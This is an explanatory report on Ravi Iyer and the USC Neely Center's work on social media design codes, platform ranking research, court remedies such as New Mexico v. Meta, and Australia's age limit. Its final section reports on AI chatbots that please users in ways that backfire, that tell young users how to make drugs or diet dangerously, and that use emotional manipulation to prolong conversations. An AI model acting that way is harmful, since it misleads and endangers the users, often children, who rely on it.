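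If the median user writes two comments a day and the standard deviation is four (both numbers are invented), an established account would begin to lose influence after ten comments a day, which would affect few people. But if more than half of a platform's users write no comments on a typical day, the median is zero, and a literal reading of the limit on newcomers would stop them from commenting at all.

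The first signers included Haidt, Haugen, the urbanist author Charles Montgomery and academics from USC, NYU, Notre Dame, Berkeley, Brown and Yale. The organizations included the Center for Humane Technology, New Public, the Tech Justice Law Project, the Prosocial Design Network and two peacebuilding groups, Build Up and Search for Common Ground. Former employees of Twitter, Facebook and Google also signed. The list was broad but not entirely independent, because it included the Psychology of Technology Institute and someone from Ranker. Few free-speech organizations had signed by late October, although Iyer said many had given advice.

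In its launch post, the Neely Center answered several objections in advance. The Center said that people who thought the code too weak should treat it as a minimum, that the code was meant mainly for large platforms, and that the Center took no position on whether governments should impose it. Mike Masnick, Techdirt's founder, wasn't entirely convinced by the code, and his doubts led to a long discussion with Iyer on the site's podcast in January 2024.

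The center's most important answer was that the code is "content agnostic," so nobody at the top has to decide which posts are good or bad. This is true of a limit on friend requests but less true of ranking by quality, because users judge the posts but the company can steer the result by choosing the question they answer. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company can try different wordings until it finds "an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention." Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether a post was "good for the world" because the answers matched its measures of misinformation.

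### What the platforms had learned

The 2024 paper collects what companies already knew about ranking content by signals other than engagement. It came out of an eight-hour workshop with 18 participants from seven large platforms, three universities and the Integrity Institute, an organization of people who do integrity work. Former employees of an eighth platform also took part. The group discussed and revised 20 draft propositions from the organizers, and the authors then looked for public evidence on each. Tom Cunningham of the Integrity Institute was the lead author, and the other nine authors included Iyer and staff from LinkedIn and Pinterest.

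The group first agreed that engagement-based ranking benefits the companies. As in the 2020 election experiments, people given a chronological feed use the platform less, and the difference lasts for months or years. On Twitter, users in a long-running group with a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Jonathan Stray, a Berkeley scientist and co-author, told Hendrix that people who keep returning to a product for years are probably getting some value from it.

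However, many participants had found that engaging posts were often of low quality, particularly in politics and health. Quality here means a score for the post itself, such as how informative or toxic it is, regardless of who sees it. Between 60% and 80% of the posts on Facebook's published lists of its most-viewed content in 2021 and 2022 failed basic checks, for instance because they were unoriginal or came from an anonymous account. Engagement from a varied audience was a better sign of quality. In a 2020 study, Facebook found that comments that appealed across political lines tended to be much better than those that appealed to one side.

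Giving quality more weight can also keep users in the long run, though it often reduces activity at first. In 2019, Facebook removed some of the quality terms from its ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had more than recovered after three months. Pre-launch tests typically run for one or two weeks, which is too short to detect either benefit.

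Five of the seven platforms already surveyed small random samples of users about individual posts. Models' predictions from these answers are rough. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means the model accounts for about 4% of the variation in the actual answers. But such predictions can still change what millions of people see. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook factored predicted answers to a "worth your time" question into its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

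Users rarely change settings, which supports the code's emphasis on defaults. A 2021 Meta document reported that 0.72% of people hid their like counts when they had to turn the feature on, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default. An X button on each post worked better than most controls. When Facebook used such feedback to predict what people would dislike, "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8–10%.

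Ranking changes typically shift well-being or polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months, and even satisfaction with the product barely changes. Iyer therefore urged researchers to stop arguing about whether social media as a whole harms mental health and to measure specific experiences, such as bullying. That is sensible advice for a company comparing two versions of a feed, but a government deciding how much to regulate still needs some idea of the total harm.

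Outsiders can't check much of this consensus. The workshop was off the record, so readers don't know which two other platforms had changed their ranking of civic and health posts as Facebook had, or how large the effects were. The public evidence relies heavily on leaked documents from Facebook. People who attend a workshop on alternatives to engagement also probably believe in them already. Several platforms said predicted survey answers were correlated with long-term use, but the authors acknowledge that they knew of no clear public evidence that using these predictions in ranking keeps people on a platform.

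The paper supports adding surveys and better quality scores to existing feeds, which its authors considered the most promising next step. It doesn't show that a platform could drop engagement altogether, as the strictest reading of the code would require. Iyer made a stronger claim than the paper does when he told Hendrix in 2023 that every effort to rank for quality he had seen had produced a positive outcome. The retention results also matter for the building-code argument. If quality ranking reliably benefits companies within two years, they mainly need information and patience to adopt it; otherwise, they will probably need rules.

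### The survey index

The center's other large project was the Neely Social Media Index, launched in July 2023, which repeatedly surveys a nationally representative panel of American adults. Participants report which services they use and what they experienced there, such as whether they saw content they considered bad for the world or made meaningful connections with others. Meta had long run a similar internal survey, which asked people whether they had experienced problems such as bullying or misinformation in the past week. The Neely index allowed public comparisons between companies.

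In the first survey, from March to May 2023, 30% of Twitter's users reported seeing content they considered bad for the world. Such reports were two to three times more common for Twitter and Facebook than for other services. When Bloomberg used the 30% figure in an article about Twitter's trouble with advertisers, Twitter's chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, called the article's data incorrect, misleading and outdated. The center replied that users' experiences complement a company's count of posts that break its rules. The two measures can differ because a post may upset many people without breaking any rule.

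Matt Motyl, a senior advisor at the center, analyzed the later surveys. By March 2024, reports of harmful content had fallen on Facebook, while on X (formerly Twitter) more users reported content that might increase the risk of violence. The share of people who made meaningful connections online was about the same in mid-2024 as 15 months earlier, but the gap between the most and least educated groups widened from 27.8 to 34.2 percentage points. Reports of meaningful connections rose for FaceTime, text messaging, Snapchat and LinkedIn.

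These questions are well chosen, because Cunningham and colleagues found that ranking changes often affect what people report experiencing. The index is much less useful for explaining why a number changed, because it has no control group. Fast claimed in USC Marshall's *Neely Center Efforts Turn Design Codes into Policy* that the center was already seeing improvements when companies changed their designs, but reports of bad content on Facebook could fall because Meta improved the feed, because there was less political news or because the unhappiest users left. Only the companies' own experiments can separate these causes, which is why Iyer keeps asking for them.

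### Moderation during a war

Iyer had been calling content moderation a "dead end" since early 2023. He told Hendrix that he chose the phrase to move people on from where they were, and that moderators still do important work. He borrowed an image from the journalist Maria Ressa, who compared moderation to scooping a glass of water out of a dirty stream, cleaning it and pouring it back.

The war between Israel and Hamas tested this view within weeks of the code's release. In an essay for TIME that November, Iyer argued that moderation "will never affect more than a small fraction of harmful content." Many of the most frightening wartime posts make general claims that nobody can disprove, such as that the other side is committing sexual assault. Some of these claims are true, and removing them could destroy evidence of a crime or a warning people need. Supporters of each side spread them faster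 than anyone can check them. People with no stake in the war also spread them to gain followers and advertising money, and can return under a new account if a platform removes their posts.

One of his examples shows how quickly facts can change. After a false post about the Church of St. Porphyrios in Gaza, church officials announced that the building was untouched. Several days later, an air strike hit it. A moderator still applying the earlier correction would have taken down accurate reports of the strike.

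Platforms also appeared to remove too much content. Human Rights Watch's *Systemic Censorship of Palestine Content on Instagram and Facebook* (2023) documented more than 1,050 takedowns and other acts of suppression in October and November. The count doesn't measure how often moderators were wrong overall, but it supports Iyer's warning that a rapid expansion of moderation brings censorship and bias. He wanted platforms to limit the activity of all accounts, stop rewarding engagement, protect the privacy of authoritative sources and favor accounts with a trustworthy history over new ones.

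Many others thought the platforms were doing too little. KQED's *Social Media Companies Get 'Big Fat F' in Moderating Israel-Hamas War Content* (2023) quoted academics and advocates alarmed by the surge of hate speech and disinformation. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organization that fights antisemitism, made a more detailed case in *Moderating Content During War*. It asked companies to put more staff and AI into enforcing their existing rules, especially against incitement. Because excessive moderation could hide human rights abuses, it also asked them to reverse mistakes and explain their decisions. It supported several measures that Iyer would like, including emergency limits on forwarding messages, warning labels that slow the spread of violent videos, and an end to profits from posting violence.

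The two sides therefore agreed on much of what a platform should do in a crisis. They disagreed about what to do first, and the right priority depends on the kind of harm. Iyer is right about the many posts that are divisive or misleading but break no rule. His argument about the "small fraction" is weaker for incitement and terrorist propaganda, because a single video or call to attack a particular place can do great damage.

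Telegram is the hardest case for him. According to DFRLab's *Distortion by design* (2023), terrorist content spread there "mostly uncontested." Telegram channels deliver posts in chronological order to people who have chosen to follow them, so better ranking would not have helped much. Limits on forwarding could have slowed the content's spread, but stopping it at the source would have required removing posts or closing channels.

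Iyer had already allowed for such cases. In *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media*, he, Stray and Helena Puig Larrauri of Build Up wrote that more aggressive moderation can't stop a conflict from escalating but "may be necessary when conflict is at a violent peak." The fall of 2023 was one of those peaks, and his TIME essay would have been more convincing if he had repeated the point there.

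## Advice to regulators and courts, and the extension to AI

The Neely Center took no position in 2023 on whether governments should impose its design code, but by 2026 Iyer was advising people who could. He argued for design-based regulation, which sets rules for how companies build their products, such as defaults and ranking goals, instead of what users may say. The Psychology of Technology Institute still listed both of his managing director posts in February 2026, and USC News described him as the Neely Center's managing director that September in *Risks faced by teens online vary by platform, study shows*.

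### Whom he advises

Iyer advises the Minnesota Attorney General's office, the British communications regulator Ofcom and The Anxious Generation's authors, according to his biography at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy research center at Georgetown University. His TIME author page also lists the first two, but names the campaign that grew out of Haidt's book instead of its authors.

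The January 2026 issue of the USC Neely Center's newsletter, *Neely Ethics and Tech Update*, mentions service on Ofcom's academic panel. It also reports that Haidt's team includes the center's design recommendations in its guidance to companies, policymakers and regulators. The center says that state attorneys general consult it and that its work informs their lawsuits, but it does not say what Iyer told the Minnesota office or what the office did with his advice.

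For most of the laws the center says it influenced, the only evidence is its own account. Fast (2025), in *Neely Ethics and Tech Update*, writes that policymakers and advocates used the design code when preparing children's design laws in Vermont and Nebraska, which their governors approved in June 2025. He also says the code was one of the models for a regulation Indonesia enacted in March 2025, and that the center formally advises the Indonesian government on measuring risks across platforms. These claims are plausible, since a Minnesota bill had already drawn on the code in 2024. But Fast doesn't say which clauses came from the code, and many other groups were recommending private accounts and safer defaults for children at the time.

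### "Better Feeds" and the year-long experiment

Iyer, Stray, Motyl and Lubin were among the 16 contributors to *Better Feeds*, which the Knight-Georgetown Institute published in 2025. *Better Feeds* recommends that platforms disclose in detail how they design their ranking algorithms, give users real choices and better defaults, and assess the long-term effects of their feeds.

The long-term assessment uses what the industry calls a universal holdout. A company exempts a group of users from its design changes for at least 12 months and then compares them with everyone else. This shows the combined effect of a year's decisions, whereas a typical test covers one change for a week or two. In a hypothetical example, a company launches 50 changes in a year, and each raises late-night use by 0.2%. A short test would probably miss an effect that small, but the holdout comparison would show the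 combined increase of about 10%.

Facebook's finding that quality ranking produced benefits only after many months is a good reason to use the longer period. But a holdout has the same weakness that Iyer and Schroeder found in the 2020 election experiments. If publishers and politicians adapt to the new feed in ways that harm people in both groups, comparing the groups won't reveal that harm.

### What a court could order

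For years, American courts dismissed most suits against social media companies. The companies relied on the First Amendment and Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. By 2026 more cases were reaching trial. A California jury found Meta and Google substantially responsible for harm from one plaintiff's social media addiction and awarded $6 million. Judges then had to consider what a losing company should do besides pay damages.

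*Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) lists orders that courts could choose from. Iyer is one of its eight authors, who come from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, the Neely Center and Tech Justice Law, an organization that represents plaintiffs in suits over AI chatbots. According to an earlier draft, the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Framework for Remedy* (2025), the three organizations analyzed nearly 100 remedies and settlements between May and October 2025, including cases from public health and gambling, and interviewed attorneys and other experts.

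The authors' first preference is to change the product. A judge could ban a feature that contributed to the harm in the case, such as infinite scroll or recommending children's accounts to adult strangers. Where a ban would go too far, the judge could order safer defaults. Limits on how much one account can do, a main element of the Neely design code, also have precedents. Thomson Reuters agreed to cap the results from its person-search tool, and the e-cigarette company JUUL agreed to cap bulk purchases.

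Chapman and colleagues expect less from tools that users must find and switch on themselves, because few people do. They would still require such tools, but would make the company prove that people who use them have fewer bad experiences. They leave out two common remedies, employee training and consent requests, because training has not been shown to improve design and people who face constant requests stop reading them. They could not agree whether courts should restrict encrypted or disappearing messages, so they made no recommendation on either.

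Other orders would change how the company makes decisions. A court could forbid bonuses tied to a harmful goal, as opioid settlements forbade pay linked to sales volume. It could also require a public archive of the company's internal documents, like the one for the tobacco industry's papers.

To check compliance, the court would appoint an independent monitor who could inspect records, interview employees and supervise audits. The company would run year-long holdouts and record why it rejected safer designs. It would also pay for repeated user surveys that it did not control. The surveys are needed because companies define harm in their own ways, which makes their figures hard to compare and sometimes irrelevant to what users complain about. Many companies are also cutting back on internal research into harm because plaintiffs use it as evidence against them, and a court order would prevent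 such cuts.

For a 2026 study in JAMA Pediatrics, Iyer and other researchers from Stanford, USC and New York University asked 472 Americans aged 13 to 17 about their experiences on 20 platforms. Iyer told USC News that unwanted contact and sexual advances were most common on Snapchat. Instagram had more unwanted sexual images, disturbing images and content that made teenagers feel worse about themselves, while TikTok disrupted sleep the most. More teenagers reported being bullied in person than on any platform. A regulator could use an outside survey like this to decide which company to examine first, though a sample of 472 includes few users of the smaller platforms.

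The framework acknowledges that measurement orders are difficult to enforce. Monitors have had uneven results in police reform, and companies can satisfy the wording of an order without changing their business. The framework describes these orders as better suited to attorneys general and regulators than to private plaintiffs, because someone has to supervise them for years.

### New Mexico v. Meta

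On June 16, 2026, Iyer, Peter Chapman of the Knight-Georgetown Institute and Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law argued for such orders in TIME. *Why Fines Alone Won't Make Social Media Safer For Kids* draws on the history of tobacco, opioids and gambling to argue that financial penalties rarely make an industry safe. The main reason, according to the framework, is that a large company can pay out of its profits and carry on. The article's example was New Mexico's suit against Meta, which a judge was then deciding.

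New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023, and the case was tried in two parts. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had misled New Mexicans about the safety of its platforms. It counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. In May, Judge Bryan Biedscheid held a trial without a jury to decide whether the platforms were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to the whole community.

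He ruled on August 6 that they were. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) adopted an analogy that Meta's own lawyers had proposed. A court may order a polluting factory to stop its emissions and repair the damage, but not to shut down. Biedscheid treated Meta's platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its product, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as the pollution. These harms also affected schools, hospitals and the police, which made them a public matter.

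Some of his evidence came from inside Meta. An internal presentation from 2022 reported that 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed behavior associated with problematic use. In a 2019 assessment, 26% of the accounts that Instagram recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers.

The evidence on mental health was more contested. A state expert, Zachary Ward, estimated that 21% of New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 with a mental health concern would not have had it without social media. The estimate, based on survey data adjusted for other causes, covers all social media, not only Meta's. Meta's experts replied that the research doesn't establish causation. The judge found their approach too restrictive and relied on the evidence as a whole, including clinicians' testimony. Iyer had advised researchers to set aside the general question of causation, but the court had to answer it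 in a public nuisance case.

Lubin (2026), in *Why New Mexico v. Meta Matters*, lists what Meta must do in New Mexico. The orders include the following:

- keep the accounts of users under 18 private by default, and stop adults they aren't connected to from messaging them;
- leave minors' accounts out of recommendations to such adults;
- have a person review reports of unwanted sexual advances within 48 hours;
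- hide like counts from minors and stop most notifications to them at night and during school;
- limit minors to 90 hours a month on Instagram and Facebook combined, or about three hours a day;
- prevent romantic or sexualized conversations between children and AI chatbots.

Meta's payments across the two phases total $942 million. The August share will pay for therapists, screening and treatment, according to Tech Policy Press' *Courts find platforms addictive and dangerous by design*. Meta said it would appeal.

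The orders go well beyond a fine and resemble the framework's recommendations on defaults, unwanted contact and reporting. However, Biedscheid declined to restrict autoplay or infinite scroll, or to change the recommendation algorithm's engagement-based ranking, which Iyer has criticized since leaving Meta.

The resemblance doesn't show that Iyer influenced the judgment. USC News says he testified as an expert on how social media affects children in "the recent Meta trial", but doesn't name the trial, and Meta had faced juries in both New Mexico and California that year. The link through Lubin is better documented. Lubin testified for the state as an expert on reducing harm from platforms, and had written with Iyer about using companies' experiments in regulation.

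### Australia's age limit

Under Australia's simpler rule, the largest platforms have had to keep children under 16 from holding accounts since December 10, 2025. In his 2023 reply to Haidt and Schmidt, Iyer had supported raising the age to 16. In July 2026 he, Haidt and Zachary Rausch defended the Australian law in *What the World Should Learn from Australia’s Social Media Law*, another essay for TIME. According to Education Next's *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?*, they wrote that platforms had removed 4.7 million accounts belonging to an estimated 2.5 million children.

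Critics pointed to surveys in which most children were still using the services. The three men answered that the law covers accounts and doesn't forbid children from watching videos without one. *Australia's Social Media Policy Is Succeeding*, a longer version of their argument in Haidt's newsletter, After Babel, compares the five studies they had found.

| Study | Measure | Reported fall |
|---|---|---|
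| First usage survey | Any use of the covered platforms | 9% |
| Second usage survey | Any use of the covered platforms | 27% |
| Qustodio | Use of each platform | Small for YouTube, much larger for Snapchat |
| eSafety, the Australian regulator | Accounts on Facebook, TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat | 30–36% |
| Molly Rose Foundation | Former account holders aged 12 to 15 with no account left | 39% |

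The pattern fits their explanation. A limit on accounts should reduce Snapchat use more than YouTube use, because YouTube works without an account and Snapchat generally doesn't. Accounts also matter for safety, because strangers' messages and most notifications depend on them.

The same figures can also support the critics, because while 39% of former account holders have no account left, 61% still have at least one. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American privacy group, cites the Australian regulator's finding that seven in ten children under 16 still had accounts months after the law took effect. Both sides can be right, since one is counting the drop in accounts and the other is counting the accounts that remain. Account-holding is the correct measure of whether companies are obeying the law, but it doesn't show whether children sleep better or suffer less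 bullying, and none of the five studies set out to measure that.

Iorio (2026) also argues, in *To protect kids online, don't ban them from social media. Regulate design*, that age limits address the wrong problem. Children who get around the limit return to the same infinite scroll and recommendations, possibly without the protections of a child's account. If lawmakers then add design rules, she sees little further use for the age limit. Candice Odgers, who studies adolescent mental health at the University of California, Irvine, likewise told Smithsonian Magazine that the task is to design safe and supportive spaces.

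Others would keep the age limit and add to it. The Policymaker's *The policy cycle propelled social media age restrictions* (2026) attributes some of the law's troubles to a rushed process that gave the public 36 hours to comment on the draft. It favors a "digital duty of care" that would require services to prevent foreseeable harm. The Australian government has promised to introduce such a duty.

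Iyer treats age limits and design rules as compatible, and his TIME essay argues that companies have been making their products safer since the law passed. Iorio's objection is strongest for children who keep their accounts, who were still the majority in the Molly Rose survey. A child who no longer has an account gets a benefit that a modest design rule might not provide. Five more countries have adopted age restrictions and at least 24 are considering them, so better evidence should come soon.

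### The free-speech objection

In the United States, either kind of law has to satisfy the First Amendment. The objection to design rules rests on the idea that choosing and ordering posts is a form of expression, like an editor's choice of what goes on a newspaper's front page. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court described platforms as making "expressive choices" that the Constitution protects, as Roll Call notes. A law that bans ranking posts by engagement changes which speech people see, even if it doesn't mention any topic.

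The usual reply, which also underlies the Neely design code, is that such rules don't depend on content. Iorio gives the example of two teenagers who can't stop scrolling, one through posts that feed her worries about her body and the other through absurd memes. A ban on using their behavior to maximize their time online would help both, and no official would have to decide which posts are harmful. Biedscheid similarly wrote that his judgment did not seek to prohibit particular content.

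As with the design code, this works better for limits on activity than for ranking by quality. Courts strike down even neutral laws if they restrict much more speech than necessary, as the Supreme Court did in 2017 with a North Carolina law that barred registered sex offenders from social media.

A current test is Florida's law, which identifies social media platforms partly by features such as autoplay and infinite scroll and requires platforms that have them to restrict minors' access. A company can avoid the restriction by removing the features. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, challenged the law in NetChoice v. Uthmeier, and a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to let it take effect while the case continues. As of April 2026, the court had not decided whether Florida may regulate the individual features. Iorio, who supports design rules, expects the state to lose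 on some features, including livestreaming and all personalized feeds.

She thinks a true age limit is almost certainly unconstitutional in the United States, because it keeps minors from speech they have a right to see. If she is right, the United States can't simply copy the Australian law that Iyer defends, and his design proposals matter more there.

### AI chatbots

Iyer's reply to Haidt and Schmidt concerned AI's effect on social media, but by 2025 he was also working on AI products themselves. He told Forbes that chatbots try to give people the answers they want, but that this can have "perverse outcomes" because people can manipulate a chatbot in ways that wouldn't work on another person. Fast quotes the remark in connection with study aids that had told young users how to make drugs or diet dangerously.

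Iyer's concern about AI is much the same as his earlier one about social media feeds. A system that learns to please users in the moment may not serve them well, and a company that profits from longer conversations has little reason to end them. With Fast and two co-authors, he warned in *Designing AI to Help Children Flourish* that children could become too dependent on AI companions and reveal too much to them.

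The Neely Center has written a second design code, this one for chatbots, including AI companions, assistants and therapists. The code is meant to keep their practical benefits while reducing their social and emotional risks. The center says it has presented its principles for AI companions to many major AI companies, but doesn't name any that adopted them. A five-year, $4 million initiative from the Knight Foundation and USC Marshall, which Fast and Iyer lead, will pay for further design codes and for surveys of people's experiences with AI, according to the center.

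The court-remedies framework applies the same approach to lawsuits. Chapman and colleagues suggest that judges could:

- ban replies that use emotional manipulation to prolong a conversation;
- give minors a default version that doesn't imitate a human being;
- limit what a chatbot remembers within and between conversations, and stop it from using those memories to aim advertisements at minors;
- order a company to delete models it built with unlawfully collected data.

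The last has a precedent in a federal settlement that required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete photographs from its facial recognition system and any algorithms it had developed from them. The authors warn that it is technically difficult to confirm that a company has destroyed a model.

Courts have had few chances to try this advice. A judge allowed the first suit against a chatbot company, Garcia v. Character Technologies, to proceed in May 2025, but Character.AI and Google settled before trial. The New Mexico order on romantic conversations is an early example of a court limiting a chatbot.

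That order also shows why Iyer's argument about content is harder to apply to AI. A rule can change how a feed ranks other people's posts without judging any of them, but a chatbot produces the words itself. A limit on daily use or on memory can still be neutral, but a ban on flattery, romance or emotional manipulation requires someone to judge what the chatbot said. There is also less evidence about chatbots. Chapman and colleagues describe harmful design in social media as increasingly well understood, whereas researchers are only beginning to identify similar practices in chatbots. Iyer could draw on years of Facebook's internal experiments when he wrote about feeds, and there is no comparable public record yet for AI companions.
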